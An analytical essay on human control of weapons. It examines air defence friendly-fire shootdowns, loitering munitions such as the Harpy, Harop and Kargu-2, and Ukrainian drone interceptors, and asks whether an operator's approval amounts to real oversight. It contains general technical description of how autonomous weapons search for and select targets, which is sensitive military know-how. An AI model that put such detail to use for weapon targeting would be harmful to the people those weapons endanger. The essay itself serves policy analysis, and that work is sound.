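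None of these experiments tested a trained missile crew under attack. Students and members of the public have less practice than a crew, and nobody dies if they make a mistake. Real failures are also much rarer than those in a laboratory, which probably makes them harder to notice. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often a Patriot operator would catch a false track, but the experiments are still good evidence that a person added to a reliable machine does not act as an independent check.

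### What the screens showed in four shootdowns

The main danger in these experiments was that people would trust a machine that had failed, but in the Iran Air disaster the machine had the important facts right. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civil and military aircraft. The year before, the captain of the frigate USS Stark had decided not to fire at an Iraqi jet, which then hit his ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Navy had since given captains more freedom to shoot.

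The Vincennes crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. They sent radio warnings and treated the lack of an answer as hostile, although the airliner's pilot was probably not listening to those channels. Aegis showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew told the captain it was descending. One likely reason, according to Bode and Watts, is that Aegis had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy A-6 that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked for the height of track 4474 would have got the height of the descending A-6. The officer responsible for air defence could have discovered the mistake from the display, but did not check. About four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar, the captain decided to fire, and the missiles killed all 290 people on board.

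The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had the same radar data and held his fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a combat aircraft. His ship was not in the gun battle, so the comparison is a little unfair to the Vincennes crew, but it shows that the data allowed a different decision. The Pentagon's investigation found that Aegis had "performed as designed" and pointed to stress among the crew. Bode and Watts place more of the blame on the way people and machine worked together. The change of track number supports their view, because a design that gives one aircraft's number to another without alerting the crew makes this mistake more likely.

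Iranian forces made a similar error on 8 January 2020, when a Tor-M1, a short-range missile system on a vehicle, fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 near Tehran and killed all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh of the Revolutionary Guards said that the air defence network had warned its units several times of incoming cruise missiles. By his account, the operator mistook the airliner for one, tried to get permission to fire, could not get through and fired anyway. The operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data.

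The display may have misled the operator. Iran's civil aviation authority later reported that the crew had moved the unit without realigning it, which left its bearings more than 100 degrees out. An airliner climbing away from the airport would then have appeared to be approaching the city. Iran was investigating its own forces, so this account needs some caution. A wrong bearing would not have hidden the aircraft's speed or height, and both suggested an airliner. The Tor-M1 has an automatic mode, but according to the Iranian account, a person decided to fire.

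The most fully documented recent case is that of the cruiser Gettysburg, which fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea in the early hours of 22 December 2024. *Five minutes of chaos*, Seck's account of the Navy's 152-page investigation, reports that the ship's system had tagged the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew thought that all friendly aircraft had landed. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening.

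The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile from the Houthis, who had been firing at the ships. The IFF equipment that should have identified the jet as friendly was not working, and the sailors on watch did not know. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land.

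The first jet's two crew members watched the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", yet the battle watch captain, who could have ordered a ceasefire, did not do so for almost five minutes. The veto failed after the mistake had become fairly obvious, and software did not cause the delay.

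The investigators held the ship's captain responsible. They found that his decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, though people at several levels could have prevented it. Their wording implies that a person authorised the shots, but the public accounts do not name the Aegis mode. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists poor joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the other ships. The summary mentions no equipment fault, so it overstates the role of human error. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults.

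Much less is known about the three F-15Es lost over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" but did not say whether the missiles came from the ground or the air. By the next day, ground fire was no longer the leading theory, according to sources cited in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles.

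Neither government appears to have published a final result. In June, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* still described the episode as Kuwaiti friendly fire. It is not publicly known what the Kuwaiti pilot's instruments showed, or whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a silent transponder is no reason to shoot, and that a pilot who gets no friendly reply should then identify the aircraft by sight. He thought the missiles had probably come from behind and homed in on heat.

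Bode and Watts's conditions fit these cases quite well, even though they devised them for operators of air defence systems.

| Shootdown | Did the shooter understand the system? | Did the shooter understand the situation? | Could the shooter question the identification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | No; the crew missed the change of track number | No | Yes, for about four minutes |
| Ukraine International 752 | No, if Iran's account of the alignment is right | No | Barely, with about ten seconds and no contact with superiors |
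| F/A-18 and USS Gettysburg | No; the watch did not know that IFF had failed | No | Yes; investigators judged that the available information pointed the other way |
| F-15Es over Kuwait | Unknown | Apparently not | Probably, if the pilot was close enough to see them |

People made the decision in all four cases, and they seem to have misunderstood the situation each time. Bode and Watts are therefore right that approval alone is not control. But the same pattern weakens their emphasis on automation, because the conditions are what anyone needs before firing at an aircraft, including a fighter pilot. Returning the decision to an operator does not provide any of those conditions.

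The four cases cannot show that people are worse than machines, because the news covers shootdowns but not the aircraft that crews correctly leave alone. The good judgement of the Sides's captain is well known only because another captain made the opposite decision.

### When a person in the loop makes the outcome worse

Some writers conclude that requiring a human decision can do harm. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, argues that whether a weapon works better with a person in the loop is an empirical question. If a ship's self-defence system protects people better without an operator, safety cannot be the reason for keeping one.

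A small calculation shows what that question involves. Suppose the machine proposes to fire at a number of tracks and is wrong about a share *e* of them. The operator stops a share *c* of the wrong shots but also, by mistake, a share *w* of the right ones. If a wrong shot does harm *F* and a missed threat does harm *M*, the operator reduces the total harm only when

*e* × *c* × *F* > (1 − *e*) × *w* × *M*

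If a machine selects 1,000 tracks to engage and is wrong about 10, an operator who catches 60% of the errors prevents six wrong shots. If the same operator wrongly stops 2% of the other 990 shots, about 20 real threats get through, and the total number of mistakes rises from 10 to about 24. The operator is still worth having if a wrong shot is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a missed threat. That could easily be true when the wrong shot would hit an airliner and another layer of defence could still stop a missed missile. It is very unlikely to be true for a tank defending itself against a grenade 50 m away.

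The airliner cases show that whether an automatic system would have avoided the human error also depends on its targeting rule. A narrow rule might have spared Iran Air 655. The US Navy reserves the fully automatic setting of Aegis for anti-ship cruise missiles, and a climbing airliner would not fit a rule written for low, fast objects. The automatic mode of Tor-M1, by contrast, reportedly targets everything its IFF does not recognise as friendly, so it would probably also have fired at flight 752.

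Davidovic's more original argument is that oversight can be an illusion even when the operator has plenty of time. Developers test a weapon together with its operators. If the operators keep rejecting correct advice, the developers change the display or the training until the operators accept it. She imagines a program that correctly identifies targets, and testers who distrust it whenever something nearby looks like a school bus but is not one. Once the developers remove the distracting image, the testers make better decisions, but they also lose some of their independence because the developers have changed what they see to make them agree with the program.

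Boardman and McNeish share part of this worry. They discuss "nominal human control", in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy or take the blame but cannot affect the result in an informed way. They accept that live supervision is sometimes impossible because an enemy has jammed the communications, the weapon must react too quickly, or one person has too many systems to watch. For these cases, they propose exercising control earlier, by limiting the area, the time and the weapon's permitted responses, and by setting conditions for aborting. This counts as meaningful control only if the people who set the limits have planned for the moral and legal problems that could arise, which is a demanding requirement.

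A more practical remedy for trained agreement is available: developers could plant errors in the machine's output during tests and count how often operators notice. In Davidovic's example, they would include some real school buses, because a display that hides a false bus may also hide a real one. An operator who approves every shot in such a test adds nothing, whatever the policy is. One who catches most of the planted errors and seldom blocks a correct shot exercises measurable control. The 1993 experiment suggests that regular exposure to failures would also keep operators more alert.

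Davidovic also doubts that choosing one target differs morally from describing a class of targets, provided the information is equally good. Her example is a fighter in enemy uniform who carries a rocket launcher towards a friendly base. An operator could pick him out, or an automatic defence could fire at anyone who met the same description. But the information may not be equally good, because whoever writes the description does so before the man appears. He may be coming to surrender, and an operator with a camera might see him lay the launcher down. Davidovic could accept this as a reason to keep the operator, since she agrees that a person should confirm each target wherever that makes the system safer. She would want evidence that operators notice such things in the time they have.

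## Loitering munitions and weapons that search for targets

The operator of a shipboard gun has little time because a missile is already approaching. A loitering munition can circle for minutes or hours before it attacks, so its operator, if it has one, may have time to study a target. However, a force can launch the munition before anyone knows of a particular target, and the munition may attack something that arrived after the launch.

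### Launching before there is a target

Homing missiles also steer themselves. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* cites the Javelin, an anti-tank missile that uses infrared to follow its target after a soldier fires it. But the soldier has already chosen the tank, and the missile flies for such a short time that it has little chance to find a different one.

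With a loitering munition, the choice of target can come after launch. Bode and Watts (2023) note in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* that the people who launch one may expect it to hit a tank or an air defence radar without knowing exactly where or when.

*Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains why defensive guns are easier to control than loitering munitions. The user knows roughly where the gun will fire, and is close enough to notice a change and switch the gun off. The targets, shells and missiles in the sky, are also simple. A loitering munition, by contrast, may be 40 km from the soldier who launched it, above a road that carries buses as well as tanks.

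Like a loitering munition, a sea mine waits for a target that nobody has picked, but it can wait much longer. A loitering munition has to stop searching when its fuel or battery runs out, although some can land without exploding and fly again after refuelling, according to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*.

Some loitering munitions home in on radar transmissions, while others send video to an operator who picks the target. Some also carry image-recognition software that could track or search for a target after the radio link fails. The table gives examples, with figures that Bode and Watts collected mainly from manufacturers and the defence press.

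| Weapon | How it finds a target | The person's part, according to the maker | Range | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Israel) | Seeker that detects radar signals | Sets the search area and the signals to attack | 200 km | 9 hours |
| Harop (Israel) | Cameras and a radar seeker | Picks the target on video and can abort | 200 km | 9 hours |
| Switchblade 300 (United States) | Cameras | Approves the strike and can abort | 10 km | 15 minutes |
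| Lancet-3 (Russia) | Camera, possibly with image recognition | Can inspect the target on video | 40 km | 40 minutes |
| Kargu-2 (Turkey) | Camera with image recognition | Carries out the strike, according to statements since 2021 | 10 km | 30 minutes |

### How much ground a search covers

A gun that can hit anything within 2 km could strike anywhere in an area of about 13 square km (π × 2²). A munition that searches a box 20 km by 20 km could strike anywhere in 400 square km, about 32 times as much. The gun's radar covers its whole area at once, but a munition's camera views only a small part of the box at any moment.

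Suppose the munition flies at 100 km/h and its camera covers a strip 1 km wide. It searches 100 square km an hour and needs four hours to cover the box. When it reaches the last strip, the commander's information from launch is four hours old, and a lorry travelling at 40 km/h can cross the box in half an hour.

The size of the area matters mostly because of what is in it. Imagine that the box contains one enemy rocket launcher and five civilian vehicles per square km, or 2,000 in all. If the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a launcher, there will be two false matches on average. A munition that attacks the first match it reaches will hit the wrong vehicle with a probability of

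1 − (1 − e^(−*m*)) / *m*

where *m* is the average number of false matches. This assumes that the software always recognises the real launcher and that the munition is equally likely to reach any of the matches first. With *m* = 2, the probability is about 57%. In an area of 13 square km with the same traffic, *m* is 0.065 and the probability is about 3%. The software is equally good in both cases, but the larger area gives it many more chances to be wrong. An operator who looked at each match on video could reject most of the false ones.

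### Harpy and its radar seeker

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed the Harpy in the 1980s and early 1990s to destroy air defence radars. Israel had been very successful against such radars in Lebanon in 1982, when it used decoy drones together with missiles that home in on radar signals. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that the Harpy came out of that experience. An ordinary anti-radiation missile has to find its radar during a short flight, but a Harpy can circle until one switches on. An engagement goes roughly as follows:

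1. Before launch, the crew sets the area to search and the radar frequencies to look for.
2. The Harpy flies to the area by GPS or along a stored route, and begins to circle.
3. Its seeker compares the signals it receives with the stored frequencies.
4. If one matches, the Harpy dives at the transmitter.
5. If the radar shuts down before impact, the Harpy can break off and go back to circling.

A newer version, the Harpy NG, can store several scenarios and move on to secondary targets if it does not find the preferred ones.

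Many writers call the Harpy fully autonomous because people send it to destroy enemy radars within a certain area and period without picking the particular radar. The original version also attacks without an operator watching, whereas a sailor can watch a Phalanx in automatic mode and switch it off.

The Harpy's use in combat is much less certain than its capabilities. IAI developed a data link in the early 2000s so that an operator could designate targets remotely. Bode and Watts, citing the ICRC, write that it is unclear whether armed forces have used weapons such as the Harpy in autonomous mode. China, India, South Korea and Turkey have all bought it.

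Radars are unusually easy for a machine to recognise because very few civilian objects transmit similar signals, so the rate of false matches should be far below the one in 1,000 in the example above. But the Harpy has no camera, and a radar beside a block of flats produces the same signal as one in a desert. Frequency alone also can't show whose radar it is if both sides use the same model, as Russia and Ukraine do with the S-300 air defence system.

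### The operator's place in Harop and Switchblade

IAI began developing the Harop in the late 1990s and unveiled it in 2009. It has daylight and infrared cameras and a two-way data link. According to IAI, an operator sends the Harop to the target area, picks a target on the video, and can abort the attack and try again with the same munition. The operator can also change the Harop's route on the way.

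Loitering weapons have not moved steadily towards full autonomy. IAI added an operator when it developed the Harop, the successor to the Harpy. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that people remotely controlled the large majority of loitering weapons in 2017. Only four operational models, all Israeli, could find, track and attack targets entirely by themselves.

Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States also started to develop fully autonomous models but cancelled them. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute this to technical problems, cost and the controversy over autonomous targeting. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not always control. Cancellation alone is weak evidence of restraint, however. For example, Watts writes that the British Army planned to send another loitering munition, Fire Shadow, to Afghanistan in 2012 but dropped the deployment because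 of doubts about its reliability. The Ministry of Defence later wrote off £95 million.

The Harop is only partly a counterexample, because it is one of the four autonomous models. It kept a mode for attacking without an operator, apparently reserved for air defences, and crews seem to prefer operator control for targets such as armoured vehicles. IAI may therefore have added the operator because the Harop had to attack targets that a radar seeker cannot recognise. If so, better image recognition would weaken the reason for keeping the operator.

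Azerbaijan used the Harop against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016. One hit a bus carrying Armenian volunteers and killed seven, according to a spokesman for Armenia's defence ministry. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that Azerbaijan reportedly used the Harop in its operator-controlled mode. This is plausible, since the autonomous mode searches for radar signals, which a bus does not emit.

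In the 2020 war, Azerbaijan reportedly converted old An-2 biplanes to fly by remote control and sent them towards Armenian air defences as bait. When the Armenians used their radars to track the biplanes, the Harops picked up the signals and dived, according to the analyst Joël Postma, quoted by Bode and Watts. That would fit the autonomous mode, but an operator could also have watched the video and approved each attack.

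The American Switchblade 300 is light enough to carry in a backpack. Its operator steers it by pointing the camera, and the onboard computer keeps the aircraft on course and can follow a moving target. The maker, AeroVironment, says that the operator must approve each strike and can call it off if, for example, a civilian walks into view. An American army award in 2015 mentioned the delivery of more than 4,000 Switchblades, but little about their use in combat is public.

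Having an operator does not guarantee a careful decision. Bode and Watts point out that advertisements show operators in calm, orderly surroundings, but soldiers who launch small munitions are often near the front and under fire. The decision may also involve very little. An official at Elbit Systems, the Israeli maker of the SkyStriker, described its targeting process as "really just dragging an icon on the screen". The Polish company WB Group claims that one person can control ten of its Warmate munitions at once. If each munition proposed a target every five minutes, the operator would have an average of 30 seconds per target.

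### Bode and Watts's study of 24 munitions

Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions, which at least 16 states have acquired. Most makers say a person must approve each attack, and more than half of the weapons reportedly let the operator abort. At least eight apparently have some form of target-recognition software. Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two, the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2.

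They conclude that some munitions have a "latent" capability to find and attack targets without a person. AeroVironment officials have given this some support by saying that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". But recognition software may only draw a box around a vehicle on the operator's screen. For the munition to attack by itself, the maker must also connect the software to the flight controls and remove the need for approval. Readers can rarely tell from a brochure whether the maker has done this, and companies have commercial reasons to make their products sound advanced. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that many of these weapons have the latent capability, but few have been shown to have it.

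The study's evidence about intended targets is stronger, because makers have less reason to be vague about them. Fourteen of the 24 munitions are designed for use against people, and makers advertise 18 for use in towns and cities. Bode and Watts consider this a significant change from the Harpy. A radar or an armoured vehicle will very likely remain a military object for as long as it exists, but a soldier can surrender or be too badly wounded to fight.

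Boulanin and Verbruggen list the Orbiter 1K among the four models that can attack autonomously, and its maker, Aeronautics, advertises it for use against "soft-shell and human targets". But Boulanin and Verbruggen also write that its autonomous mode seems to be reserved for attacking air defences, so the advertisement does not show that it finds and attacks people autonomously.

Bode and Watts also argue that loitering munitions can have "wide area effects", a term that campaigners apply to inaccurate artillery and large bombs. The anti-personnel and anti-armour models in the catalogue have ranges of 5 to 50 km. A munition with a 50 km range can reach anywhere in a circle of about 7,850 square km, and perhaps nobody knows at launch where in that area the warhead will explode.

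This comparison is only partly convincing. A Kargu-2 carries at most 1.3 kg of explosive, enough to kill people nearby but not to damage a whole district. If an operator picks the target on video, the uncertainty at launch is also resolved before the attack. The comparison is much more convincing for a munition that picks its own target, because the uncertainty lasts until impact. Limits on the area and duration of a search, which Bode and Watts want in a treaty, would reduce that uncertainty.

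### After the radio link fails

A small drone often loses the link to its operator just before it hits, because jamming is strongest near the enemy and hills or buildings block the signal as the drone descends. Terminal guidance is software that steers the drone through this last part of the flight. The operator marks a target on the video while the link still works. The software then finds the same patch in each new image and steers to keep it centred. Ukrainian forces have used strike drones with this kind of guidance during the war with Russia.

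If a drone flying at 20 m/s loses its link 500 m from the vehicle its operator marked, it flies the last 25 seconds by itself. The vehicle's crew could climb out and surrender in that time, but the operator could not see them or stop the attack. The drone is still semi-autonomous under the American definition, like a homing missile, because the operator chose the vehicle.

A drone's classification can change if its software loses the target behind smoke or a tree. The drone might carry on to the last known position, break off the attack or look for something similar. If it attacks a similar object, it has selected a target that no person picked. That strike would look the same from the ground, and even on video from another drone, as a strike on the vehicle the operator marked.

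General claims about robotic warfare do not distinguish between drones that fly themselves and drones that choose their own targets. Bode and Watts quote Lieutenant Colonel Yaroslav Honchar, who said in October 2022 that Ukraine "already conducts fully robotic operations, without human intervention". He could have meant drones that fly an entire mission by themselves, so the remark does not establish that software chose any targets. Russia's Shahed-136, for example, can reportedly fly up to 2,500 km without a pilot, but it goes to coordinates that someone has entered. Bode and Watts do not count it as a loitering munition because it does not loiter.

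### Claims and evidence about the Lancet

ZALA Aero, a Russian company in the Kalashnikov Group, makes the Lancet-3 and advertises it as "capable of autonomously locating and striking a given target". The weapon also has a video link through which an operator can inspect the target before the attack. Both descriptions may be accurate if the weapon has more than one mode.

Russia began using Lancets in large numbers in October 2022. Bode and Watts, whose evidence on Ukraine ends in January 2023, cite an analysis by Oryx, a group that documents equipment losses from photographs and video. Oryx found that Lancets had struck a range of Ukrainian targets with varying accuracy, and that their software seemed designed mainly for stationary objects. Some videos show soldiers running away seconds before impact, probably because they had seen or heard the drone.

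This is good evidence that the Lancet works as a weapon but very little evidence that it searches for targets autonomously, because the videos do not show whether a person or the software picked the target. Later versions may also differ from those of 2022.

According to Kalashnikov, another ZALA munition, the KUB-BLA, flies to coordinates that someone enters by hand or takes from an image. Many English-language reports stated that it used artificial intelligence to recognise and classify targets in real time. Bode and Watts traced that claim to a Kalashnikov fact sheet about a recognition system that ZALA was developing, which did not mention the KUB-BLA.

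### What happened with the Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people comes from one paragraph in a report of more than 500 pages, which a UN panel of experts on Libya submitted in March 2021. The paragraph concerns fighting in March 2020, when forces of the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli drove back troops loyal to General Khalifa Haftar.

The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage, in which the panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. The panel added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

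The panel's wording does not establish that an autonomous weapon hunted people, although news reports presented this as the first time one had. The word "or" leaves open which weapons made the attacks. A munition that does not require a data link may still have had one, with an operator watching the video. Even without a link, it might have flown to coordinates that someone had entered. The panel called the capability "fire, forget and find", which implies a search, but it did not describe a particular strike that involved one. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis, points out that the panel did not say for certain that these systems killed anyone.

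STM, the Turkish maker of the Kargu-2, has described the drone in conflicting ways. Before the UN report, it advertised the drone as having "both autonomous and manual modes" and deep learning, and a promotional video from 2018 appears to show it identifying and hitting a parked pick-up truck. After the report, STM said that the operator carries out the whole strike and that only the drone's navigation is autonomous. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* covered the denial. Hakan Güleryüz, then STM's chief executive, said that the drone could not select a target and attack "unless an operator pushes the button".

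Bode and Watts think that STM probably changed how it described the drone but left the drone itself largely unchanged. The new wording appeared soon after the bad publicity, which supports their view, and STM had a reason to play down the drone's autonomy once journalists were writing about killer robots. But the older claims may still be false, because STM also had a reason to exaggerate that autonomy when it was looking for customers.

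The public evidence therefore suggests that the Kargu-2 may have been able to attack by itself, but does not show that it did so in Libya. Flight logs, software from a recovered drone or testimony from the crew could settle the question, but none of these is public.

### The Swedish test of September 2026

*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a more recent test in which a Swedish drone with NATO-backed AI picked its own target and bombed it, using a map that people had drawn. If people set only the area and the drone chose the object, the drone fits the American definition of an autonomous weapon, because drawing a boundary does not select a target, just as setting a Harpy's search area does not select a radar.

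A tighter boundary can still greatly reduce the risk. If an officer reduced the search box in the earlier example from 20 km by 20 km to 2 km by 2 km, it would contain about 20 civilian vehicles instead of 2,000. The chance of hitting the wrong one would fall from 57% to about 1% with the same software. This depends on the real target staying inside the smaller box, and on no large group of civilian vehicles entering it after the officer sets the boundary.

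A successful strike shows that the drone can do the task, but not how often it would make a mistake. To be 95% confident that a weapon picks the wrong target in fewer than one attack in 100, testers would need about 300 attacks in a row without an error, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. The result would apply only to conditions like those of the test. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen found that target recognition deteriorated rapidly in bad weather and cluttered surroundings. Image recognition has improved much since then, but an enemy can add clutter on purpose. Bode and Watts warn that this may push fighting into towns, where software has more trouble picking out vehicles and more civilians are nearby.

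## Pressures to remove the operator, and moves to keep one

Each new test of a weapon like the Swedish drone makes it easier to believe that armed forces are sliding towards full autonomy. On this view, the pressures of war push the operator out in steps that forces seldom reverse: an operator who approves every shot soon only watches, and is later removed. If this is true, operators should have less to do where the pressure is greater, their role should shrink after the pressure rises, and forces should find no easier way to relieve it.

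Ukraine is the best place to test the claim, because its forces face mass raids, fast targets, jammed radio links and a shortage of operators all at once. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) gives similar reasons for both sides' interest in AI drones.

### Forty drones and two operators

If 40 drones reach a defended area at even intervals over four minutes and two operators share the approvals, each operator has 240 seconds for 20 drones, or 12 seconds per drone. If the interval between drones halves, each operator has 6 seconds per drone. The table also shows what happens if an operator needs 20 seconds to examine a track properly.

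| Raid | Time per drone with two operators | Drones that two operators can examine properly | Operators needed to examine all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 drones in four minutes | 12 seconds | 24 | 4 |
| 40 drones in two minutes | 6 seconds | 12 | 7 |

A commander who cannot find more operators could switch to automatic mode or let operators approve engaging several drones at once. An article in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, predicts that overloaded decision-makers will bundle their decisions and treats this as a sign of trouble, though it isn't necessarily one. If the 40 drones came in eight groups of five, each operator would have a minute per group, and a minute spent on five similar drones from the same direction may be more useful than 12 seconds on each. The danger is that an operator could approve an attack on a friendly aircraft that has strayed into the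 group.

In real raids, operators run out of time because the drones arrive in clusters. Russia launched more than 1,900 drones between 22 and 28 November 2026, according to the Ukrainian General Staff's count in UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. That is about 273 a day, or one every five minutes across the whole country, which would be easy to supervise if the drones were evenly spread.

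Approval has often not been the main bottleneck. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) interceptor steers it into the target by video, and even a highly skilled crew can intercept only one target at a time, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s autonomous Shahed killer costs $3,500 per unit* (2026). If each flight took four minutes, two crews could attack only two of the 40 drones, however quickly someone approved the shots. Automating the flight would help them far more than automating the approval.

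Large numbers also strain the people who choose targets for attack. An opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, states that Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and asks when human validation of such a list becomes a fiction. The answer depends heavily on staffing. At that rate, a new target appears about every 50 seconds, day and night. One reviewer could not keep up for long, but ten on duty together would have more than eight minutes for each target.

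### Six seconds against a jet drone

Russia launched about 2,800 jet-powered attack drones in August 2026, up from about 350 in June. UNN's *Russian jet-powered UAVs are making Ukraine’s mobile air defense teams ineffective* relays these figures from The Times, along with an estimate that mobile gun teams have about 60 seconds to respond to an older Shahed drone but only six to respond to a jet-powered one. Kyrylo Sazonov, a Ukrainian serviceman, gives the same two response times in 24 Канал's *Чому реактивні дрони не збивають на кордоні* and says he heard the 60-second figure from crews. Neither article describes a measurement of these times.

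Speed explains only part of the drop from 60 seconds to six. An older Shahed flies at roughly 180 km/h and the fastest jet version at about 600 km/h, so speed alone would cut 60 seconds to 18. The rest may come from the jets' altitude or from imprecise estimates. But six seconds is plausible for a gun with a range of 1 km, because a drone flying at 600 km/h covers that distance in six seconds. An operator who took two seconds to confirm the target would use a third of the time available for firing.

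However, the operator can approve the shot before the drone is in range. If radar finds the drone a minute earlier, when it is 10 km further away, a person can identify it then and authorise the gun to fire once it comes close. The drone's speed makes approval impossible only if the crew first sees it at about the range where they must shoot.

### Jammed links and lost crews

Jamming gives designers a reason to use terminal guidance, which lets a drone finish the last few seconds of its attack without the operator. It has also led them to control drones through a fibre-optic thread, which jammers cannot block, so the operator keeps the video and can keep guiding them until impact. Russia introduced these drones in 2024 and Ukraine quickly copied them, according to International Policy Digest.

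An operator's link can also cause problems without being jammed. In October 2026, speed limits on Starlink satellite terminals slowed Ukrainian drones, and officials said their interceptors could not reliably catch Russian jets at lower speeds, according to Fakti.bg's *Russia surprises Ukraine with jet drones*. An interceptor that needed no link after launch would have avoided the problem.

The harshest pressure is the shortage of people. According to The Cipher Brief, one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, and front-line units often have only 50 to 60% of their authorised strength. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". The near-term aim was to let operators control drones from anywhere in the country, not to take them out of the decision, but the ultimate objective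 was full autonomy.

Manufacturers have started on the first of these aims. Janes (2026) reports that General Cherry has given its Bullet interceptor a remote launch capability. MaXon Systems, a Kyiv start-up, plans to let one operator manage several launch sites from tens or hundreds of kilometres away. Remote operation protects crews, but it makes the system more dependent on its communication links, and managing several sites gives each operator more to watch. These effects could increase two of the other pressures to remove the operator.

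### What Ukraine's interceptors and turrets do by themselves

Announcements of "autonomous" Ukrainian weapons may describe weapons that are only unmanned. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes that the Ukrainian military uses the two terms interchangeably and has no formal definition of autonomy or autonomous weapons.

In June 2026, for example, Fedorov announced that MaXon's interceptor automated 95% of the process of intercepting a Shahed, according to hromadske's *Ukraine successfully tested an autonomous drone interceptor for Shaheds*. The interceptor takes off at the press of a button, climbs to a set height and waits. An operator watching a radar display picks a target and presses Start, and the drone flies to the target and steers itself into it. The operator can cancel the attack until impact, according to razomua.media's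 *One Click—and the Drone Flies Itself*.

The 95% figure is the share of the work that the system automates, not its hit rate. Choosing the target is one step in that work, so a weapon can be 95% automated and still be semi-autonomous under the American definition if an operator makes that choice.

F-Drones advertises its LITAVR interceptor as "100% autonomous", yet an operator has to press Start and later Intercept. Interfax-Ukraine's *F-drones showed the operation of the world's first 100% autonomous copter drone-interceptor* describes how LITAVR catches up with its target, slows down a few hundred metres away and follows it until the operator confirms the strike. The arrangement is clever because the operator can study the target during the flight instead of delaying the launch. It would work less well against a jet, which could outrun the interceptor while it waits for confirmation.

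Automated gun turrets are harder to classify. One front-line model finds a drone, tracks it and calculates its path, and the operator confirms the shot with a button. More than ten units were using it by May 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *AI turret for drone interception deployed on front lines* (2026). In October, Ukraine had 12 turrets in Kyiv to shoot at jet drones. In CNA's *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones*, air force spokesman Yuri Ignat said that these turrets use cameras and AI "to eliminate the human factor". He may have meant human aiming, human approval or both.

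| System | What the machine does | What the person does | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaXon interceptor | Launch, flight and final approach | Picks the target; can cancel | Several Shaheds shot down, according to the maker |
| LITAVR interceptor | Take-off, pursuit and locking on | Starts the flight and confirms the strike | Field test by the maker |
| Front-line turret | Detection, tracking and aiming | Confirms the shot | More than ten units |
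| Kyiv turrets | Detection and gunfire | Not clear from official statements | Some jet drones shot down, according to the air force |
| Octopus interceptor | Detection and interception | Supervises, without approving each interception | Described in an opinion article |

The claim about Octopus comes from an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, which is thin support for something so important. If it is right, Ukraine has at least one interceptor in the supervised category. Fedorov, by then out of office, went further on 12 October. He wanted a new interceptor, which had shot down two Geran-5 jets near Kyiv, to become able to "detect and intercept Russian drones without operator intervention", according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Former Defense Minister showcases combat results of new interceptor drone*.

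### What the success rates measure

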